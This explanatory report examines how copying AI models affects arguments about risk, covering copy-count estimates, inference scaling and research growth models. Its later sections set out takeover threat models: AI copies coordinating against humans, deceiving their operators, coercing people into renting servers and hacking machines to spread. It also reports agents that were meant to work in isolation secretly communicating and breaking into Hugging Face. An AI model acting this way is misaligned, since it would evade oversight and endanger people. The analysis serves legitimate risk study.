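# How copying and parallel deployment of AI systems bear on arguments about risk and governance

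## What it means to copy an AI system, and what is in dispute

Copying an AI system means duplicating the file that holds a trained model and running the duplicate as a separate system. AI companies do this routinely so that one chatbot can answer many people at once. Some writers on AI risk and governance infer from this that AI labour could grow very suddenly. Others infer that one defect could appear in every copy at once, that nobody could recall a model after its file had leaked, or that governments must have their rules ready in advance. Writers still disagree about whether copying only makes known risks larger or also creates new kinds of risk.

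### Weights, instances and agents

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece (a token) at a time. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The developer runs the model over a vast body of text, compares its predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its next predictions. The total number of calculations this takes is called the training compute. When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a file, and anyone who has that file can run the model. Running the model to produce output is called inference.

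An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own working memory. Instances can be hard to count because one chip can process several conversations in parallel, and one conversation can move between machines. In an example from the philosopher David Chalmers, one step of a conversation runs in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the physical instance, a chip running the model at a given time, from the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation. The virtual instance is the more useful unit for questions about how much work AI systems can do, because it is the one that has a task.

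A model's working memory is a cache of the lists of numbers it computes to encode information about each token it reads or writes. The model retrieves relevant information from this cache to predict the next token. Beckmann and Butlin give figures for Llama 3 70B, which is at least twenty times smaller than the leading models. At the 101st token, each prediction draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, and each link carries 128 numbers. The cache belongs to one conversation and is not stored in the weights file, so a fresh copy starts without it.

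An agent is an instance that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a program for executing code, and that acts over many steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. Many agents that run at the same time and exchange information form a swarm. An agent can also start copies of itself during a task. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe an agent that splits a complex task into subtasks, gives each to a new copy of itself and combines the results.

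### Duplicating the file, running it and getting work from it

Arguments about copying often run together three things that cost very different amounts.

Duplicating a model's file costs almost nothing, because nobody has to repeat the training. Running an instance uses computing power, memory and electricity for as long as it runs, and copying the file does not supply the chips. To do useful work, an instance also needs tools, data about the job, and permission to act. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore distinguish the model from its deployment in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Agents with read-only access to a database cannot alter it directly, however capable the model is and however many agents are running.

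Developers run so many instances because doing so spreads the cost of training. If training costs F and running one instance costs c, the average cost per instance across N instances is F/N + c. As N grows, the training share shrinks towards zero, while the running cost stays the same. For example, a hypothetical training bill of $1 billion comes to $1 million per instance across a thousand instances and $1,000 across a million. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread vast training costs over millions of instances, and that systems of many agents are, at least in this sense, central to transformative AI. A developer that has already paid F has a strong incentive to run as many instances as customers will pay for.

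### What copies have in common

Copies of a model share the same weights, and so share everything that training put in them, including knowledge, habits of response and flaws. In April 2024, after users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same file and that the file never changes (quoted in Willison, 2024).

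Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model, recommends imagining a thousand different people sending the same message before answering it. Because these people may have different intentions, a reply is more like a policy than an individual choice. The constitution also says that some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million could do harm with the reply. A human adviser who misjudges one client has made one mistake, but a misjudgement in a model's weights can recur with every client who asks the same question.

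Copies with identical weights can still behave differently. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws at random from those probabilities, so two instances with the same prompt can give different answers. Instances with different prompts can diverge much further, and Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which prompting alone radically changes a model's behaviour. Copies also have separate tasks, contexts and memories, so an instance working on one person's tax return cannot see the conversation that the same chip is processing for someone else.

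Whether copies of an AI system are one thing or many is unsettled. *The Artificial Self* defends several coherent ways of drawing the boundary of an AI's identity, around the instance, the model or the persona (the character the model adopts). The question matters in practice because ending one instance need not end the others. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) makes this point. In that paper's scenario, a maintainer proposes to shut down a model's current deployment and hand its work to either an identical deployment or an unrelated model. Both would do the job equally well, so the task gives no reason to prefer one over the other. If a model did treat its copies as itself, threatening to switch off one instance would be a weak check on its behaviour.

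### Pooled learning

Copies can also learn from one another in a way that people cannot. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023), a pioneer of neural networks, traces this difference to hardware. A machine could learn roughly as a brain does, by exploiting the quirks of one particular piece of analog circuitry. It would need very little power, but its knowledge would be lost when the device failed, so Hinton calls such computation mortal. Another machine could acquire that knowledge only by imitating the first one's outputs, which is slow. Digital computers, by contrast, can run exactly the same model on different hardware, so thousands of identical copies can each study different data and then pool the results by averaging the changes to their weights.

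Suppose n copies share the weights w, and copy i computes a change Δᵢ from its own data. Every copy then replaces w with w + (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)/n. After the update, the copies are identical again, and each has learned something from all n bodies of data. The method needs identical copies because a change to one weight is useful only to a model in which the corresponding weight does the same job. In his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at Bristol, Hinton says digital copies share information millions of times more efficiently than people do.

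Current AI systems pool what they learn during training. Hinton says that averaging weight changes is why chatbots like GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The pooling stops once a model is deployed. Clinton's account of the unchanging file describes one company in 2024, and Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general case in 2026, in which a deployed language model can respond to new instructions and examples without its weights changing. If one instance works out how a customer's accounts are organised, other instances benefit only if surrounding software saves the lesson as text they can read, or if the developer trains on it and issues a new file. People also share knowledge by reading one another's notes. Hinton's argument explains well why a single model contains so much knowledge, but it gives much less reason to expect deployed copies to learn collectively.

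### Thirty years of the argument

The idea that copyable minds would upset the economy predates today's AI systems. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it, called an upload, on a computer. Copying an upload produces two identical minds, which then diverge as their experiences differ. A copy needs no upbringing or professional training.

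Hanson considers an upload who is a contract lawyer and agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If nobody forcibly prevents it, she keeps agreeing until the wage for contract lawyers has fallen to about the lowest that any such upload will accept. By then, a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of her. The limits on this growth are economic and political, since somebody has to pay for the copies and others may try to stop them. Hanson also raises two problems that later writers took up. Pirates who got hold of one copy could make millions more, and a large family of copies might do poorly in trades that need creativity because its members think too much alike.

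Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compares copying a digital mind with raising a person. A child takes nine months to gestate and two or three decades more to become a productive worker, and in the United States raising one for 18 years cost between $216,000 and $252,000 on average. Copying a digital mind requires only access to the hardware that runs it. Sotala also estimated how many copies one mind could make by hijacking computers, as criminals do when they assemble a botnet. The largest botnet in the research he cites had 350,000 members. The speed of a home computer can be estimated from the volunteer project Folding@home, whose 290,000 machines reached about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or some 3.4 billion each. Sotala assumed machines a hundred times as powerful, which gives the botnet about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If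 each mind needs 10¹³ operations per second, that is enough for 12,000 copies. The requirement per mind is the weak input, because nobody knew what a digital mind would need, and a tenfold error there changes the number of copies tenfold.

*Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reprinted by the research group AI Impacts, lists duplicability among ten advantages of digital minds. Software can fill all the available hardware with accurate copies of itself, whereas a human newborn starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned. Bostrom also describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the coordination problems of human groups. He imagines a billion copies synchronising their databases so that each has whatever any of them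 learned in the previous hour. Models whose weights stay fixed in service do not do this. Nor are shared weights enough to make a copy clan, because instances of today's models take their tasks from different users and so may not have a common goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most recent argument in this line, and they apply it to actual products. On the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, they argue that a small civilisation's worth of AI minds exists as soon as a company releases a model and starts enough instances to meet demand. They estimate that around 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. They write that population growth that takes humans centuries could take AI minutes, so once AI is capable enough that a million instances could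 take over the world, a million would soon be running. That speed requires chips that are already available, because more can only be built, in their words, "at the speed of industry". They concede that today's instances do not all work in harmony, and they put little weight on the analogy with a human population because they doubt that an instance will ever be much like a person.

### What copying has to explain

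Copying now figures in arguments about AI risk in four ways. First, it allows many instances of a model to run at once. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has calculated how many copies could run on the computers that trained a model. Second, copying spreads a model's faults, so errors that would otherwise have cancelled out may coincide. Third, it puts a model beyond control once other people hold the file, or once an AI system can set up copies by itself. Fourth, it shortens the time to respond, because a developer can start instances faster than a parliament can pass a law.

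These arguments rest on different assumptions. The argument about losing control of the file requires only that the weights be easy to copy, since a thief can buy chips later. The argument from numbers requires computing power at once, and work that many instances can usefully share. The argument about shared faults requires that many people rely on the same weights for something important, even if the system is not very capable and few instances are running. The argument from time depends on how quickly instances can start compared with how quickly institutions notice and act, so spare computing power matters to it as much as the file does. A shortage of chips would therefore weaken the case for a sudden surge of AI labour but barely affect the worry about leaked weights.

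### Larger risks or new ones

Sienicki and Sienicki are sceptical of how much follows from copying alone. They point out that software replication, automated planning and learning from feedback all have long histories. They accept that learned models differ from earlier software such as word processors because a model can support many tasks that its developer never listed. Even so, they call the number of copies "an inadequate measure of effective capability". An instance may lack the judgement and experience of the expert it seems to duplicate. Instances working in parallel may produce outputs that are not independent of one another, and their coordination may be unreliable. Sienicki and Sienicki also accept that copies can share vulnerabilities, but they hold that whether the gain in productive capacity or the shared weakness dominates depends on the design of the particular deployments,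 not on replication alone. Their argument is conceptual. They identify gaps in the inference from many copies to great capability, but do not estimate how large those gaps are.

Hammond and colleagues hold that populations of AI agents bring risks of their own, which work on single agents will not necessarily address. They sort the failures by what the agents want and what people want from them:

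- miscoordination, where agents have the same goal and still fail to cooperate;
- conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate;
- collusion, where agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, in which they ought to compete.

Conflict is the most important case. Even if every agent serves its owner faithfully, the agents can end up in a destructive contest when their owners' interests diverge, and making each agent more faithful does nothing to prevent it. Hammond and colleagues add that errors which are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network, and that a group may acquire dangerous abilities or goals that none of its members has. When they wrote, in early 2025, groups of advanced agents were still rare, and much of their argument rested on analogy and small experiments. Since then there have been incidents such as the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform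 Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Their claim must be narrowed before it applies to copying. The taxonomy includes risks that emerge among many agents, risks that differ in kind, and risks that become much harder to handle, and this last group may include old risks on a larger scale. The agents also need not be copies, since two different models from rival companies could have the same conflict. Copying matters because it makes large populations of agents cheap to create and their members alike, but "homogeneity and correlated failures" is only one entry in a long table of dangers.

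The disagreement comes partly from different comparisons. Sienicki and Sienicki mostly compare AI with earlier software, where copying is nothing new. Hammond and colleagues mostly compare many agents with one, although they also claim a difference from less advanced technologies. Both can be right. Evans and colleagues focus on remedies. The main method of correcting a model's behaviour, training it on human feedback, resembles a parent correcting a child, and they argue that it cannot scale to billions of agents. They instead propose institutions for agents, with fixed roles like those of judge, attorney and jury in a courtroom. They base this proposal on an analogy with human societies and report no test of it.

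This report uses its own criterion to decide whether copying enlarges an existing risk or creates a new one. Copying enlarges a risk if tests of one instance predict the risk and the same remedy works at scale. It creates a new risk if the risk appears only in a population of instances or needs a different remedy.

A model that gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000 will do so about a hundred times a day if it handles ten million conversations daily. Enough test conversations will reveal the rate, and a single round of retraining can correct every copy that the developer runs, so copying makes this risk larger but does not otherwise change it. Two purchasing agents that drive each other into a ruinous bidding war pose a different kind of risk, since each may pass every test alone and neither has a fault to retrain. The risk from a stolen model file is harder to classify.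 Tests of one instance predict quite well what the stolen copies will do, but the risk counts as new because the developer's corrected file will not reach the thief's machines. Pirated word processors pose the same difficulty, so "new" here means new compared with one instance under its developer's control, not new in the history of computing.

Whether a risk needs a different remedy also depends on how broadly one defines a remedy. Hardly any risk will need a different one if "better engineering" counts as a single remedy, but nearly every risk will if each patch counts separately. Asking who has to act is more useful. A fault that the developer can fix by changing one model is an old risk at a larger scale. Copying has changed the problem if the fix requires customers to buy from different suppliers or governments to control who holds the model file.

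## Estimates of how many copies could run at once

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one instance of it, so the chips that trained a model can run many instances at once as soon as training ends. Estimates of the resulting workforce range from about a hundred thousand workers to several hundred million. They differ partly because of different assumptions about hardware, but mainly because of different assumptions about how much computing power it takes to do one person's work.

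### Deriving the number

Suppose training a model took C calculations over T seconds. The hardware then performed C/T calculations a second. If one instance needs f calculations a second, the same hardware can run this many instances at once:

N = C / (T · f)

The numbers in this example are illustrative and describe no particular model. Training takes 5 × 10²⁶ calculations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, so the hardware performs about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. The model needs 2 × 10¹¹ calculations to write one token, and each instance writes 10 tokens a second, so each instance needs 2 × 10¹² calculations a second (f). Dividing the hardware's rate by f shows that it could run about 29 million instances at once.

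The result is so large because training involves so much text. A model performs roughly two calculations per weight for each token it writes. Training takes roughly six per weight for each token, since the developer also has to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with P weights that processes D tokens in training and writes v tokens a second in use, C is about 6PD and f is about 2Pv. The size of the model then cancels out:

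N ≈ 3D / (v · T)

*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* points out that the more compute a system takes to train, the more copies of it that compute can run, as long as developers enlarge models and their training data together. If both grow tenfold, training takes a hundred times as much compute, while running an instance takes only ten times as much. Hardware that can finish the larger training run in the same time can therefore run ten times as many copies of the larger model as the original hardware could run of the smaller one.

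The shorter formula also shows that the example's figure of 29 million instances is generous. A model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ calculations per token has about 100 billion weights, so its training would have to cover more than 800 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 used about 15 trillion, which would give about 520,000 instances. That count leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and which adds a good deal of text that the model writes itself.

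In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous writer devrandom (2024) reached a similar order of magnitude from the speed of actual chips. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 24,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. One H100 can run the model at about 2,000 tokens a second, shared among many conversations. If each conversation runs at 40 tokens a second, one chip could run 50 instances at once, and the training cluster could run about 1.2 million.

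A compute overhang, also called a hardware overhang, exists when there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software. The developer of the first system able to do a person's job could then start a million copies on the day training ended, without building more chips. devrandom expects an overhang for human-level AI if developers reach that level with something like today's language models. The overhang would be smaller at that point, devrandom adds, if a group of weaker models could reach the same level earlier, at a higher cost per task.

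### From instances to workers

The formula gives the number of text streams the hardware can produce. Converting that into a number of workers requires several more assumptions.

The number of copies that can run at once depends on how fast each one runs. The hardware in the example produces about 290 million tokens a second in total, which the developer can divide among 29 million instances at 10 tokens a second or 2.9 million at 100. Speed matters for work in which each step depends on the one before. *How large of an army could you make with the first 'human-level' AGIs?* illustrates this with a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A billion people with one second to solve it would make no progress, but one person with a billion seconds, or about 31 years, should find it easy.

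Each instance also takes up memory. A model built like Llama 3 70B stores 2 × 8 × 80 × 128, or about 164,000, numbers in its cache for every token it has read or written. At two bytes per number, an instance 100,000 tokens into a task uses about 33 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. On long tasks, the chips spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating, so they run fewer instances than the formula gives.

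Even on short tasks, chips rarely work at full capacity. C counts the calculations that the chips performed in training, so the formula holds only if they are equally busy when running the model. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, assumes in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) that chips running models achieve only 5% to 30% of their theoretical maximum. If the chips in the example ran at 40% of their maximum in training and run at 10% in use, the estimate falls from 29 million instances to about 7 million.

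How much work the copies could do depends most on how many tokens each task takes. An instance that writes 10 tokens a second day and night produces 864,000 tokens a day. If a day of human work takes about that many, 29 million instances do the work of 29 million people. If each task needs 100 times as many tokens, the same hardware does the work of only about 290,000 people. Nobody has measured how many tokens it would take to do jobs that no AI system can yet do.

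### Published estimates

Several later writers start from Karnofsky's (2022) estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He adapted his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI would require. Karnofsky supposed that a system able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer would arrive around 2036, and that it would take 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ per second to run. The amount of computing used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

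That would be more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky set the running cost at about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate and assumed a training run about ten times as large as her report's central estimate of what would be possible in 2036. Cotra's central assumptions put the system's arrival later, and Karnofsky says they would give even more copies.

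*How large of an army* applies the same formula but assumes 10¹⁷ calculations for each second of human-equivalent thought. Replacing Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ with that figure reduces his estimate from 300 million copies to 300,000. Training runs would be larger by 2050, however, and the paper estimates that about a million copies could then run at 100 times human speed. Its 80% confidence interval for any given year spans three to six orders of magnitude, so the estimate shows little more than that the number could be very large.

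Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the resources used to train a "powerful AI" could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He is repeating a definition he published in October 2024, and he says the number of instances matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. A million instances at those speeds would do the work of 10 million to 100 million people if they never had to wait, but Amodei allows that the physical world or other software may slow them down. Later in the essay he asks readers to picture a country of 50 million geniuses, an illustrative number for which he gives no calculation.

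Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate starts from hardware that already existed. Based on press reports, Epoch AI put the computing power that OpenAI used for running models at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, enough for about 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 billion and 600 billion calculations per token, so this is enough for roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on usage was similar. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. Assuming 4,000 tokens per message, and adding a quarter for customers whose own software calls the model, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

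That volume is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025. To produce 19 trillion tokens a day, each instance would have to write about 1,100 tokens a second. Either one of the estimates is very inaccurate, or they are based on different definitions of an instance.

Converting tokens into an equivalent number of people is harder still. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and by that measure OpenAI's output equals that of 80 million people. But in a study by the evaluation organisation METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000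 to around 300 million.

Dividing the same hardware's capacity by a common guess at the brain's computing power, 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would give only about 100,000. Epoch AI calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is 70 times smaller. The 7 million covers only tasks that AI systems can already perform, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

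The most recent estimate concerns AI researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's current computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The paper has more than 20 authors, including Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

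In their supplementary materials, Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's capacity at about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily capacity by that average gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, and "at least millions" refers to the low end. The weak point is the 500,000 figure, which measures how much models wrote while attempting the tasks. An attempt of that length may not be worth a top researcher's day of work.

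The estimates are easier to compare if each is expressed as the number of calculations needed for one day of one worker:

| Estimate | Hardware | Calculations per worker per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | That of a future training run of 10³⁰ calculations | 9 × 10¹⁸ | About 300 million for a year |
| *How large of an army* | That of a training run affordable in 2050 | 9 × 10²¹ | About 1 million, each at 100 times human speed |
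| devrandom | Meta's cluster for Llama 3 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 million |
| Epoch AI | What OpenAI used to run models in 2025 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 7 million |
| Chan and colleagues | What OpenAI can use to run models in 2026 | 5 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ (at Epoch AI's cost per token) | 20 million |

The estimated cost of a day's work is more than 10,000 times as high under the most expensive assumption as under the cheapest. The estimates based on language models are low because they apply the running costs of today's systems to more capable ones. Chan and colleagues state that their estimate depends on expert-level systems costing about as much to run as present ones.

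### Thinking longer instead of running more copies

When OpenAI announced its model o1 in 2024, it showed that the model did better on hard mathematics if it used more computing on each question. Toby Ord of Oxford University explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a developer can therefore raise performance by increasing inference per task instead of enlarging the training run. Each copy then uses more of the hardware, so fewer copies can run at once. In the updated version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord calculates that a hundredfold increase in inference cuts the number of copies a hundredfold. When first ready, a model improved this way could take on only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model whose ability came from training. He adds that one could equally think of the number of copies as unchanged and each as 100 times slower.

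The 1% figure holds only if the rival model needs no more compute per token. A rule of thumb in Ord's earlier paper equates two orders of magnitude of extra inference compute with 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 orders of magnitude of initial training compute, a factor of about 25. If a developer split that factor evenly between model size and data, the model would be five times as large and each copy would need five times as much compute to run. On equal hardware, the share would then be closer to 5%, which is still a large reduction.

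Ord also concludes that if the first human-level systems cost far less than human labour, their developer can run them at a profit and spend the profit on more chips and more copies. If they cost more than human labour, this expansion does not start at once, and researchers and governments have time to study the systems before they transform the economy. According to Epoch AI's prices, GPT-5 can do a debugging task for $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for the same work. If human-level work took 100 times as many tokens, the same task would cost $100 to $1,000, and hiring the engineer would usually be cheaper.

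Ryan Kidd, of the AI safety training programme MATS, raised the same objection to Karnofsky. In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), he points out that OpenAI's o3 at its highest setting cost about $3,000 for a single puzzle in the ARC-AGI benchmark. If the first human-level systems are that expensive to run, he finds it much less plausible that hundreds of millions of copies would suddenly be running.

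Running many copies is one way to use more inference on a problem. A developer can let one instance reason at length, or have a hundred instances work on the problem and combine their answers. Noam Brown, in his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, lists multi-agent methods alongside longer chains of reasoning as ways to get better performance from more inference. The number of instances is therefore partly the developer's choice, but running more of them does not make up for the reduction in workers when each task needs more inference. If one person's work takes 100 times as much inference, the hardware in the example supplies 290,000 workers, whether each consists of one instance that writes 1,000 tokens a second or a hundred that write 10 each. Inference scaling does not change the total amount of computing, so tasks that need no extra reasoning can still have all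 29 million instances.

Gwern, another pseudonymous writer, gave a stronger reply in a comment on Kidd's post. A developer can use expensive reasoning to produce worked solutions, remove the dead ends, and train a new model on the result. The new model reaches the answer with much less reasoning, and repeating the cycle could cut the running cost from 1,000 times the old level to 100, then 10, then 1. DeepMind developed its Go-playing systems this way, using long searches to train a network that eventually played at about professional strength without any search.

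Ord discusses the same cycle and accepts that it could lead to rapid progress. It is uncertain how widely the cycle would work, because it requires a reliable way to tell good solutions from bad ones. A game of Go has a winner, and a program can be tested by running it, but other commenters on Kidd's post asked how an essay or a proof written in ordinary English would be judged.

### Falling prices

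The cost of running a model of a given ability is falling fast enough to make any of these figures obsolete within a year or two. Emberson and Roodman's report *The plunging price of thought*, listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. At that rate, falling costs would offset a hundredfold increase in inference per task in a little under two years, and Kidd's thousandfold increase in under three.

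Part of the fall in price comes from better chips, which don't increase the number of copies that existing hardware can run. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found annual price falls between 9-fold and 900-fold, depending on the task, and judge that a substantial part came from software. They conclude that even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply a fully automated research workforce by 100 within months or years. Whether that many researchers would speed up progress is a separate question, which growth models address. Developers are also buying more hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

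The trend applies to a fixed level of performance, so it mostly allows more copies of models that are no longer the best. A developer's newest model may need more inference per task than any earlier model, so few copies may be able to run at first. Falling prices are therefore consistent with Ord's claim about the first day, but they limit how long the shortage lasts. If the trend continues, governments would have about two years before a hundredfold shortage ended.

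### From numbers to power

Karnofsky uses his estimate to argue that AI systems could defeat humanity, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, without being more intelligent than people. Bostrom and others had imagined a system so intelligent that it could invent overwhelming weapons or manipulate anyone. Karnofsky thinks several hundred million systems with the skills of well-paid scientists, engineers and traders would be enough. They could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it until they numbered in the billions. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

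The growth in this argument depends on the prices that Ord questions, because copies that cost more than they earn cannot pay for further copies. The number of copies is also a weaker guide to their impact than the comparison suggests. A commenter on devrandom's post asked why a few million AI workers should outcompete 8 billion people, who could already have put far more effort into AI research if they had thought it worthwhile. devrandom answered that people are poorly organised and have a civilisation to keep running, while the AI systems could concentrate on improving themselves. That answer depends on the AI systems being well organised and free to choose their work.

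Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people consistently build AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reasons to later essays. Amodei grants that his "country of geniuses" would have a good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and says the key question is whether it would. He rejects the view that training inevitably makes AI systems seek power, because models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text instead of one fixed goal. But he thinks some models will develop coherent and destructive behaviour, and that testing may miss it.

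Copying only partly supports the assumption that AI systems would act together against humans. If one instance had this aim because of its weights, other instances of the same model might well have it too, but a rival company's model has different weights. Karnofsky's argument depends on the rival's copies joining in as well. In response to the objection that many companies and governments will own AI systems, he says that what matters is the total number of AIs compared with the total number of humans. This is true only if AI systems from different makers would side with one another against their owners.

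The systems would also have to coordinate without being stopped. Karnofsky says little about how, beyond suggesting they could open email accounts and write to one another. Chan and colleagues describe a case of unauthorised coordination, the Hugging Face incident, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated over a makeshift message board. A conspiracy of hundreds of millions would be much harder to hide. If one copy in a million gave the plan away, 300 million copies would produce 300 disclosures. Karnofsky expects scattered warnings of this kind but doubts they would be enough, since warning signs also precede civil wars and revolutions, which still break out quickly once people see a chance of winning.

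Finally, the copies need hardware that nobody can switch off and a way to act in the physical world. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit or threaten people into renting servers for them, or deceive the company that runs them about what its servers are doing. Amodei adds that they could take control of existing robots and that people often act on behalf of someone they have never met. Building a robot army would take longer. Software can be copied almost instantly, but as Denain and Rivière note in *How fast could robot production scale up*, each robot has to be built in a factory, which needs components and workers. A takeover soon after training would therefore have to rely on people and existing machines.

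Karnofsky thinks the danger would remain even if people ran only a few human-level systems. Most of the world's computers would still be available to anyone who could rent or hack them, which the researcher Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself and earn the money for more. In this argument, the initial number of copies matters much less than how much hardware is within reach and how well its owners guard it.

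## Growth models of an AI research workforce

Better software lets the same chips run more AI workers, and if those workers do AI research, they can write that software themselves. Economists and AI researchers use growth models to ask whether this loop would accelerate AI progress or slow as improvements became harder to find. The answer depends on a handful of quantities, several of which nobody has measured.

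### The loop and its equation

Suppose a company's chips can run a million AI researchers, and these researchers find a way to run the same model with half the calculations. The same chips can then run two million researchers. They look for a way to halve the calculations again, which is harder to find than the first. Progress is accelerating if they take less time than the original million did, and slowing if they take more, even though the workforce has doubled.

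Most of the models use an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

g = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the software, g is its growth rate, E is research effort and c is a constant. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. A λ below 1 means two researchers achieve less than twice as much as one, because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Doubling the level of the software divides the growth rate by 2^β, because researchers have already made the easiest improvements.

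If the number of researchers stays the same, E is constant and growth slows as A rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). On this evidence, better software accelerates progress only if it also adds research effort.

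Copying can add that effort. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so E = kA, where k is another constant. Substituting kA for E gives:

g = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort as r = λ/β, so growth accelerates only if r is above 1.

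In an example with λ = 1, the first doubling of the software takes 12 months. If r = 1.5, then β is 2/3. That doubling also doubles the workforce, but the greater difficulty of further progress divides each researcher's output by 2^(2/3), or 1.59. Progress is therefore 2/1.59 = 1.26 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 9.5 months. If r = 0.8, then β is 1.25, each researcher's output falls by a factor of 2.38, and the next doubling takes 14.3 months.

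| Doubling of the software | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.5 | 12 | 14.3 |
| Third | 7.6 | 12 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 6.0 | 12 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 4.8 | 12 | 24.0 |

At r = 1.5, doubling times shrink so fast that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about 58 months. The early rows of the table could still be plausible even if there is a limit to how much software can improve.

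The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. If r stayed at 1.5 and λ were 0.5, the second doubling would take 10.7 months instead of 9.5.

Replacing E with kA is safe if every improvement lets the company run more copies of an equally good model. Other improvements make training more efficient, so the company can train a better model on the same chips. A better model is not equivalent to more copies of the old one, and Chan and colleagues concede that it may be wrong to treat effort as growing in proportion to A in this case. Yet the existing estimates of r for AI research measure training efficiency. Nobody knows whether the compute needed to run a model, which determines how many copies the company can run, responds to research in the same way.

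In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that a model of rising efficiency describes a "labour explosion", not an explosion of intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

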